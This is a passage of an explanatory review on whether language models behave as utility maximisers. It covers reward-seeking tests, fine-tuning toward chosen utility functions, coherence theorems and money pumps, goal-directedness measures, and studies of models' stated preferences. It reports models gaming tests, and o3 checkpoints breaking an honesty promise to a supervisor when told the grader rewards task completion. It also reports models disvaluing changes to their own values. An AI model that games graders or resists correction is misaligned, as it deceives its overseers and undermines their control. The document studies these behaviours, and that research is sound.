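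Language models often exploit flaws in their tests, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. In a follow-up post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that this "reward hacking" doesn't refute the essay, because finding an unintended solution is different from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. He also points to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude was gradually encouraged to tamper with its own reward function but almost never did. A commenter on the post doubted that the distinction between the two behaviours is natural. They are certainly hard to tell apart from the outside, since a model that changes a test to get a pass could be doing either.

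### A test for reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues found a way to test part of the question. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores the model's outputs. A reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

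The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which implied that graders prefer one way of writing code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies' behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking in that setting. The documents must give graders and users different preferences, because otherwise a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards and do it to please them. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

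They then applied the method to checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in training, from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest but can finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

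| Checkpoint | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise in most cases before reading any documents. The rate stayed about the same after it read that the grader rewards finishing the task, but fell to 9% after it read that the grader rewards honesty. On 14 coding tests, the checkpoints also tended to side with the grader more as training went on. Their preference changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

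Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the trained model's by 86.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pay attention to its grader, even against its developers' wishes. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because it might instead satisfy its grader to avoid further changes to its parameters. The definition deliberately covers both motives. The results also don't show how o3 behaves after safety training, or how reward-seeking it would be outside coding and similar tasks.

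The results also support Turner's original point that reward doesn't become the goal by definition. The early checkpoint had also been trained on rewards, yet its behaviour depended much less on the grader. Greater dependence is a problem for designers because a reward-seeking model's behaviour can change with its beliefs about the grader. Designers can predict its choices from the intended utility function only while the model believes that the grader's rewards match that function.

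### Training a model to follow a chosen utility function

A designer who already has a utility function can also train a model on the choices the function implies. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues did this with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and two utility functions from economics. The self-interested function counts only the agent's own expected payoff. The moral function gives equal weight to that payoff and to what the agent would get if the other player followed the same strategy.

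The training examples came from a game in which each of two players cooperates or defects, and the second player moves after seeing the first player's choice. In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34. Based on data from human players, the agent expects the second player to cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% of the time after defection. Moving first, it therefore expects

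cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

so the self-interested agent cooperates. Moving second after the other player has cooperated, it defects, because 90 is more than 81.

The moral agent would cooperate in both cases. It is equally likely to play either role, and in the human data the first player cooperates 33% of the time. Returning cooperation then lowers its expected payoff slightly, from 51.2 to 49.7. But if both players returned cooperation, each would get 81, whereas if both defected in reply, they would average (90 + 34)/2 = 62. The moral function gives returning cooperation a value of 0.5 × 49.7 + 0.5 × 81 = 65.3 and defecting in reply a value of 0.5 × 51.2 + 0.5 × 62 = 56.6.

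Lu and colleagues wrote 400 such examples for each function, including the calculations, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Before training, GPT-4o returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people, and it hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. After training, the self-interested version never returned cooperation, while the moral version did so 89% of the time. Instructing GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral, without training it, produced less consistent differences.

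However, neither version fully learned its utility function. Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to each model's choices in three games. The fitted function had one weight for the moral rule and another for a dislike of getting more than the other player.

| Weight | GPT-4o, fitted | Self-interested, intended | Self-interested, fitted | Moral, intended | Moral, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
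| Moral rule | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |

The self-interested version also cooperated every time it moved first, even when this was clearly a mistake. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, mutual defection gave each 15, and one-sided defection gave the defector 90 and the other player 10. By the model's own estimates of what the other player would do, cooperating would yield about 27 on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model cooperated because cooperating first was the right answer in many of the training examples. It seems to have picked up a habit of cooperating first along with the reasoning the examples were meant to teach.

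The training did affect decisions outside these games. When the models set prices in a simulated market and the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested version chose the price that economic theory predicts for self-interested competitors, while the moral version charged less.

### Changing a model's attitude to risk

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained small open models to follow utility functions over money. They first checked whether the models already had one. They asked each model to choose between pairs of lotteries, fitted many kinds of utility function to its answers, and used the best one to predict its choices in new pairs, where random guessing would be right half the time.

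| Model | Training | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Specialised for mathematics | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trained for reasoning | 60.1% |

Instruction tuning made both models' choices easier to describe with a utility function, even though nobody had given them one. Wang and colleagues also conclude that a utility function describes models poorly after RLHF, but the evidence is weak because the low scores among the further-trained models come from a mathematics model and a reasoning model, neither of which is a typical RLHF assistant.

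The researchers then chose target functions with different attitudes to risk. An agent with logarithmic utility, one of these functions, would value an even chance of $100 or $200 at about $141, less than the average of $150. An agent with the most risk-seeking function would value it at about $179. Training a model on sample choices taught it the target, but showing it up to 40 of them in the prompt did not. After supervised fine-tuning, the models matched the target's choices in 58% to 97% of new cases, depending on the model and the function. After DPO, they matched in 85% to 98%. Perfect agreement was impossible because the target choices included some randomness.

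The new preferences only partly carried over to other situations. The DPO models still did much better than chance when choosing among four options instead of two. On a questionnaire about risks in different parts of life, the training clearly changed their answers about money but affected their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life much less. A designer who trains a model on lotteries can't assume that it will be equally cautious about everything.

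### Penalising incoherent choices

In the experiments above, someone had to choose the utility function. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes training a model to be consistent without specifying what it should prefer. It relies on theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when some utility function, set of probabilities, or both can account for them. Developers would generate artificial choice problems, measure how badly the model's answers violate the axioms, and add the result to the training penalty. This would need no human feedback or correct answers.

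For probabilities, the penalty is the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose the model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. A bettor who stakes 50 cents against each gains 5 cents whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.05. If the probabilities added up to 1, the bettor could not guarantee a profit.

The penalty for choices measures how far the model's purchases contradict each other. Suppose it buys five loaves for $10 when loaves cost $2 and apples cost $1, then buys five apples for $10 when the prices are reversed. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $5 and had money left over, so no utility function that values both goods fits the two choices. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore alternatives costing more than half the budget, so the penalty is 0.5. A third penalty tests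 whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can together explain a model's investments.

Developers could also word the same problem in different ways and penalise the model when its answers differ. This could expose the kind of disagreement that Ford and colleagues found between answers to questions about single items and answers to questions about pairs.

Andrews reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well the penalties would work. Simple tests might have little effect, because GPT-3.5's choices between two goods in an earlier study already had an average penalty below 0.003. Tests with more goods and more choices would be harder to pass. Andrews also warns that a perfectly coherent model's beliefs and preferences "could be terrible". For example, a shopping assistant that always put the seller's profit ahead of the customer's interests could avoid every penalty. Developers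 would still need another training signal to make the preferences good, and Andrews presents the penalties as an addition to methods such as RLHF.

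## When a utility function describes what a system does

The experiments in the previous section fitted utility functions to models' choices, and Andrews proposed training models until some function fits. A fit alone is uninformative, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose an assistant sends reply A on Monday, C on Tuesday and B on Wednesday. The assistant perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other, and a stopped clock maximises a similar function. Bales (2023) concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that if we know only that a system behaves as if it maximises expected utility, we know nothing about what it will do.

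### What makes the description informative

We can write down the trivial function only after the behaviour is over, so it can't predict what the system will do. One way to fix this is to restrict what the utility may depend on. If it may depend only on which item an agent ends up with, and not on when or how the agent got it, then some behaviour doesn't fit any utility function. For example, suppose we offer an agent every possible pair from a set of items and record which one it picks each time. The table shows the share of all possible answer patterns that agree with some ranking of the items.

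| Items | Pairs | Patterns that fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 45 | About 1 in 10 million |

An agent that picked at random would usually pass the test with three items but almost never with ten.

The restriction has to suit the system. An assistant may prefer polite wording, and a test that measured only whether customers got their refunds would make it seem inconsistent. Bales adds that we must restrict the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or may be certain that it won't rain.

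We can also prefer simple functions. A function that lists a thousand past choices is about as long as the record of those choices, while "maximise the customer's score" takes one line. The most direct check is to fit the function to some choices and use it to predict others, as Wang, Li and Chen did with lotteries.

### Why behaviour does not determine the goal

Even a utility function that predicts every choice an agent makes may not describe what the agent wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R combined with a planner, which is whatever turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, so if an assistant always sends C, at least three pairs of reward function and planner fit.

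| Reward function | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted score, R | Picks the reply with the highest reward | Sends C |
| Minus the predicted score, −R | Picks the reply with the lowest reward | Sends C |
| Zero for every reply | Follows the rule "send C" | Sends C |

Further observation can't separate these descriptions, because they imply the same behaviour in every situation. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we can choose the planner freely. This is a worse problem than the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale, which never affect a decision, because a helper who adopted −R as the agent's goal would work against the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without assumptions about the planner, a helper can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible helper.

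Choosing the simplest description doesn't settle whether the reward is R or −R, because changing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to a description's length. It may even favour the wrong answers. A very short program can turn a record of the behaviour into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. A planner that picks the highest reward then reproduces the behaviour exactly. A rule without a goal, as in the last row of the table, is about as easy to produce. By contrast, a description that separates what people want from their mistakes has to record the details of their biases. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a realistic description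 needs this extra detail, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language for measuring length.

They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply. The von Neumann-Morgenstern procedure assumes, for example, that people choose the gamble they prefer. Anyone can read a wrapper's planner in its code, so the problem mostly concerns its users. If a customer keeps paying for a gym they never visit, an assistant that has learned only from payments can't tell whether the customer values the membership or keeps forgetting to cancel it.

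### Money pumps

Many writers on AI safety have argued that sufficiently capable agents will maximise expected utility whatever their goals, because any other agent could be led to give up things it values for nothing. The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any trade to an item it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It then holds A again but has lost $3, and the trader can start over. No utility function over the three items fits these preferences, since it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A).

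In Bales's version of the argument, an agent that violates any of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms is vulnerable to a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, so it won't be vulnerable to such trades. It will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximises expected utility.

Bales finds fault with each part of this. There is no money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, a 0.1% chance, or any chance at all. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed. Bales thinks we could still assume continuity to keep the model simple.

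He also doubts that competent systems must be safe from money pumps. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies compete fiercely, yet many of their boards decide this way. Exploitable preferences do no harm until someone knows about them, has something to trade and wants to take advantage. Such a person can often gain by lying or using better information instead, which works even against a perfect utility maximiser.

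Satisfying the axioms everywhere also takes effort that developers could spend on making the system better at something else, and exact maximisation takes too much computation when there are many possible states. More intelligent agents are also not always more coherent. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because people have more complicated preferences.

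Finally, trivial utility functions are also a problem for the money-pump argument. The agent that paid 3 to get A back fits a utility function if the utility of an item can depend on the time. It might value C more than A at the first trade, B more than C at the second, and A more than B at the third. The argument therefore can't count any agent as incoherent without a restriction on outcomes, and whoever uses the argument has to justify that restriction from knowledge of the system.

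Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that the work that goes into a system will push it towards approximate maximisation, mostly in situations it often meets and in those where people could exploit it. This seems right, but it leaves open how close the approximation will be and what goals the system will have.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the argument's use of the completeness axiom. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley finds that none of the cited theorems shows this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone can exploit an agent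 whose probabilities violate the rules of probability, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness requires an agent either to prefer one of two options or to be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can do neither, even if it has to choose something. He calls this a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar, in which case they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

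A money pump can exploit such preferences. Suppose the agent holds the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers to swap them for the album. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers to swap the album for the egg without the dollar. The agent again has no preference and may accept, in which case it has lost a dollar for nothing.

The agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades, though. Thornley proposes that it follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

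He also shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B, because B is worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. But by transitivity, C is then also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both B and C were worse than A, and would have kept A.

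The policy doesn't help the agent with circular preferences in the same way. After swapping A for C, that agent would have to refuse B, because it prefers A to B and has already turned down A. It would avoid the loss only by acting against its preference for B over C. So money pumps remain a reason to avoid circular preferences, even if they aren't a reason to have complete ones.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected to its definition of a coherence theorem. On a looser definition, which the commenter attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in some way. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem may well count under that definition. This is mostly a disagreement about words, and it doesn't affect the policy. Another commenter said that Thornley would need a more convincing case against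 completeness and against other ways of constructing the money pumps. That is fair if he is arguing that advanced agents will have incomplete preferences, but he claims only that money pumps give little reason to expect complete ones.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour rather than describe how an agent decides, though he doesn't develop the point. This is plausible for a single series of trades, where an agent that gives up the egg and the dollar, then keeps the album, behaves exactly like one that gives the album the highest utility. Over several series, however, the two can behave differently, because an agent with gaps in its preferences may trade the album for the egg if it never held the extra dollar but must refuse if it did. A utility function over items alone can't predict this, so the observer would have to include the agent's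 history in the outcomes.

### Agents and devices

Formal measures of goal-directedness score how well a goal predicts what a system does. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may describe a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of his examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than a desire to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's network is much easier to describe as trying to win at Go than by listing its parameters, even if it plays without searching ahead.

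Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. An observer starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the system is an agent and that it is a device. Under the agent hypothesis, it has one of several goals and usually takes a best action for that goal, with some rate of error. Under the device hypothesis, it responds to its current situation by a fixed rule, also with some errors. Bayes' rule then gives

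P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test uses a triangle that moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. In the table below, the middle columns give the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

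| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Below 0.1% |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Above 99.9% |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Above 99.9% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

A system can thus be quite inefficient and still count as an agent. The result for the path with two balloons depends on letting agents change goals. With a single fixed goal, the figure for the agent hypothesis rises to 92.1 and the comparison favours the device hypothesis. The random path also shows that a high probability for "device" doesn't mean the observer has found a good rule, since both hypotheses predict that path badly. The answer always depends on which goals and rules the observer has thought of.

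### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure that gives a degree. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by assuming that it chooses at random. An agent may pursue U well or badly, so they compare it with a whole family of policies, the most random ones that achieve each possible level of expected utility. For a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

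π_b(d | s) ∝ exp(b × E[U | d, s])

The number b sets how strongly the policy favours high utility, like 1/β in the formula for RLHF. If there are n options, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

MEG(π) = the maximum over b of E[ln π_b(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where the average is over the situations and the choices that π makes. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms.

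For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best prediction in the family, at b = ln 2, also gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, and one that moved at random would get 0.

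The result doesn't change if you multiply the utilities by a constant or add a constant to them. Reversing their sign doesn't change it either, because b can be negative. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time therefore also gets 0.19, which repeats the ambiguity between R and −R. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance.

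If we apply the formula to the assistant's three replies and use the predicted score as the utility, it gives 1.10 for a maximiser, 0.22 for the policy trained with β = 1, and 0.34 for the base model. The base model gets more than the model trained to raise the score because it favours common replies, which happen to score badly. Its average score is 5.45, below the 6.67 that a random choice among the three replies would average, so it looks as if it were trying to lower the score. We could instead compare each policy with the base model's probabilities. The base model would then get 0, and the other two policies would get their KL divergences from the earlier table.

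The result also depends on which outcomes the utility covers. A mouse that always goes left gets 0 if the utility covers only cheese and 0.69 if it covers being on the left. If the utility may cover the policy's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest possible value, which brings back the trivial function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. One would have to choose something the text affects, such as whether a user's program runs. A low value may mean only that the observer measured the wrong thing.

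In experiments on a small grid with a cliff, the measure fell as the policy became more random, as it should. It also fell as the target area grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. Calculating the measure requires running different policies in the environment, which may take too much computation for large systems.

A utility function that fits well in one environment may also fail in another. The earlier agent learned to run right, but "get the coin" would have predicted its behaviour very well during training. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might expose such false goals. Kenton and colleagues (2023) use the same idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition. If we move the coin and the agent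 still runs right, the coin was not its goal. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test when they changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match.

### The base model, the character and the wrapper

Anyone fitting a utility function to an agent built from a language model must first decide which part of the agent the function should describe.

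A utility function would be a long and awkward summary of what a base model does on its own. One view in AI alignment treats the model as a simulator, which can produce the words of many different agents without sharing their goals. Asked to continue a detective story, it will write the detective's plans and the murderer's plans equally well. Its training text comes from people with conflicting aims, who often pursued them badly, and much of that text, such as the date at the top of a letter, isn't an attempt to achieve anything. Training also rewards the model for spreading probability across several words when the next one is uncertain, whereas a maximiser has no reason to become more random when it is unsure.

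Pre-training scores a model's predictions of text that already exists, so the model's output never changes what comes next and is never rewarded for its consequences. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that pre-training gives a model the single goal of predicting text accurately. An agent with that goal should try to make its text easier to predict, for example by repeating one word forever, and should try to avoid being switched off, but pre-training rewards neither behaviour. The argument doesn't carry over to RLHF, where developers sample a model's replies and reward the model for them.

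A character that the model plays is often a better candidate for such a description. If the prompt introduces a chess player who wants to win, the goal of winning may predict the character's next moves well. That goal stops being a good predictor when the scene ends or the prompt changes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) summarises two views of what happens when developers turn a base model into an assistant. According to the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, pre-training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so the goals belong to the Assistant. According to the opposing "Shoggoth" view, the underlying model is itself an agent that only plays the Assistant, and its own goals may be "alien or inscrutable".

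If the goals belong to the Assistant, a prompt that replaces the Assistant with another character should replace the goals too. If they belong to the underlying model, some preferences should persist across all its characters. But persistent preferences wouldn't prove that the goals belong to the underlying model, because the same training may have influenced every character.

A wrapper's code may contain a utility function, but the system can still behave according to a different one. In the earlier example, a wrapper chose a refund (expected utility 4.5) over an apology (4). The designer had set the utility of a customer satisfied by a refund at 5. Suppose the wrapper instead gets that number from the language model, which is playing a thrifty shop manager and outputs 4. The refund's expected utility is then 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the wrapper sends the apology. The code still picks the action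 with the highest expected utility, but the manager's utility function now predicts its choices.

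## What tests of language models' preferences show

An ordinary assistant's choices may fit a utility function even though nobody gave it one. To test this, researchers ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether a single set of numbers accounts for the answers. The model answers for itself in these tests, unlike in the earlier questions about hotels and flights, where it answered on behalf of a user.

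### Forced choices and the Thurstonian model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. In some, the model receives a kayak or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. The researchers showed 23 language models two of these descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only a letter as the answer. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the two descriptions to cancel out any general liking for A or B.

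Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. After each round of questions, they fitted utilities to the answers so far, then chose new pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities or had appeared in few comparisons.

The fit uses the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it turns comparisons into numbers, but it gives each outcome a normal distribution of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. A chooser behaves as though it drew one utility for each outcome and picked the higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then

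P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the mean of x is 1 higher than the mean of y. If both variances are 0.5, the square root is 1 and the language model chooses x 84% of the time. If the variance of y is 3.5 instead, the square root is 2 and the figure falls to 69%. The extra parameter allows for outcomes that the language model judges inconsistently.

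Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, chose more decisively, and that the fitted utilities predicted these models' choices in new pairs more accurately. Their preferences also formed cycles less often, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

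The researchers also trained a linear formula to estimate each outcome's utility from the network's internal activity as it processed the description. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The network's activity therefore contains information about which outcomes it will choose, but the network may not use that information when it acts.

### Gambles, means to an end and free-text answers

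The Thurstonian model infers the distances between utilities from how reliably a language model chooses one outcome over another. These distances need not match those inferred from choices between gambles, so comparing the two is a real test.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore added gambles to the list of outcomes. Suppose the fitted utilities of $0 and $100 are 0 and 1. An even chance of either should then have a utility of 0.5, and if its fitted utility is 0.4, the error is 0.1. The average error was smaller for more capable models, both for these gambles and for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. Part of this test is easy to pass, because any chooser that ranks a gamble between its best and worst prizes can't have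 a very large error.

The researchers also tested whether models value some states as means to others, using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. Suppose working hard gives a 70% chance of a promotion and not working hard gives a 20% chance. If a promotion has utility 1, no promotion has utility 0, and effort matters only for its results, then working hard should have utility 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. The fit became much worse when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. These results are consistent with models valuing some things as means, but a model might also rate hard work highly because so much of its training text praises it.

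The last of these tests used open questions instead of multiple choice, such as which painting the model would save if the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum caught fire. The researchers checked whether the model's answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions as they get larger.

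### What the models seemed to prefer

Some of the fitted preferences were ones that no developer would have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve to each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

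The exchange rate between lives in two countries depends heavily on a, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. Suppose two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by 1.15. If a is 0.5, the exchange rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10. If a is 1.15, the rate is only about 2.7. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a modest preference between countries combined with little sensitivity to how many people live or die, which is a different fault from a strong preference for one country.

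Larger models also placed less value on futures in which their preferences had been reversed, especially when the reversal was severe. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values. However, larger models assigned lower utility to gaining power by coercion.

Models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training data is the cause. A model's utilities also depend on the character it plays. When the researchers had a model answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A model's default answers may therefore describe the assistant character better than they describe the underlying network.

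### Retraining toward a citizens' assembly

To replace unwanted preferences, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer like a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. To simulate the assembly's vote on each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, added a political party to each at random, and had a larger model vote as each person. The simulated citizens did not deliberate, so the procedure resembles a poll more than an assembly.

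If four of the six chose outcome x, the target probability p for x was 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Training minimised

−p × ln P(x) − (1 − p) × ln P(y)

where P is the small model's probability for each answer. This is lowest when P(x) equals p, so the model learned how divided the citizens were as well as which side won. A second term kept the network's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been before.

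After training, the model's agreement with the majority vote on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These questions paired outcomes from the same set of 373, so the result is weak evidence about outcomes the model had never compared. The share of free-text answers that maximised the model's fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues describe this share as mostly preserved, but it was low even before training.

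### Consistent answers and maximisation

Critics replied that the study had shown only that a model's answers to simple questions agree with each other. A utility maximiser must also act to bring about what it prefers. People's behaviour often contradicts their stated preferences, as when someone says that health matters more than money and then works through an illness. On this view, the model's answer about the burning museum is just another stated preference, because no painting is at stake. The critics wanted evidence that the same utility function accounts for a model's actions in varied tasks where those actions have consequences.

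Preferences measured with one kind of question won't necessarily show up when a language model is doing something else. This is so even though a model can act only by producing text. Asking a model what to do can be similar to watching it act, particularly if it is an agent whose text may be a command that a program carries out, but that doesn't show that its preferences carry over to other tasks. The word "maximisation" isn't worth much argument, since a loose enough definition would cover any system with consistent answers. It is more useful to ask how far the consistency extends and whether the fitted utilities predict anything besides more answers of the same kind.

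### Option order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether small changes to the prompt affected the models' utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, renamed the options, and placed the questions after long passages of code. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the utilities were highly correlated across these versions. However, the outcomes included things as different in value as kayaks and asteroid impacts, so the correlation could be high even if many choices between similarly valued outcomes changed.

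Close choices also tended to depend on the order of the options. When neither outcome was a clear favourite, GPT-4o usually chose A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose B, whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, and this made the fitted utilities predict new choices much better. But averaging would also help if a model slightly preferred one outcome and had a stronger bias towards one position.

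*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* independently tests the effect of option order, as well as several axioms. Twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They had to answer immediately with a single letter. In every test where one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it. Eleven also had very few cycles in their preferences, scoring at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

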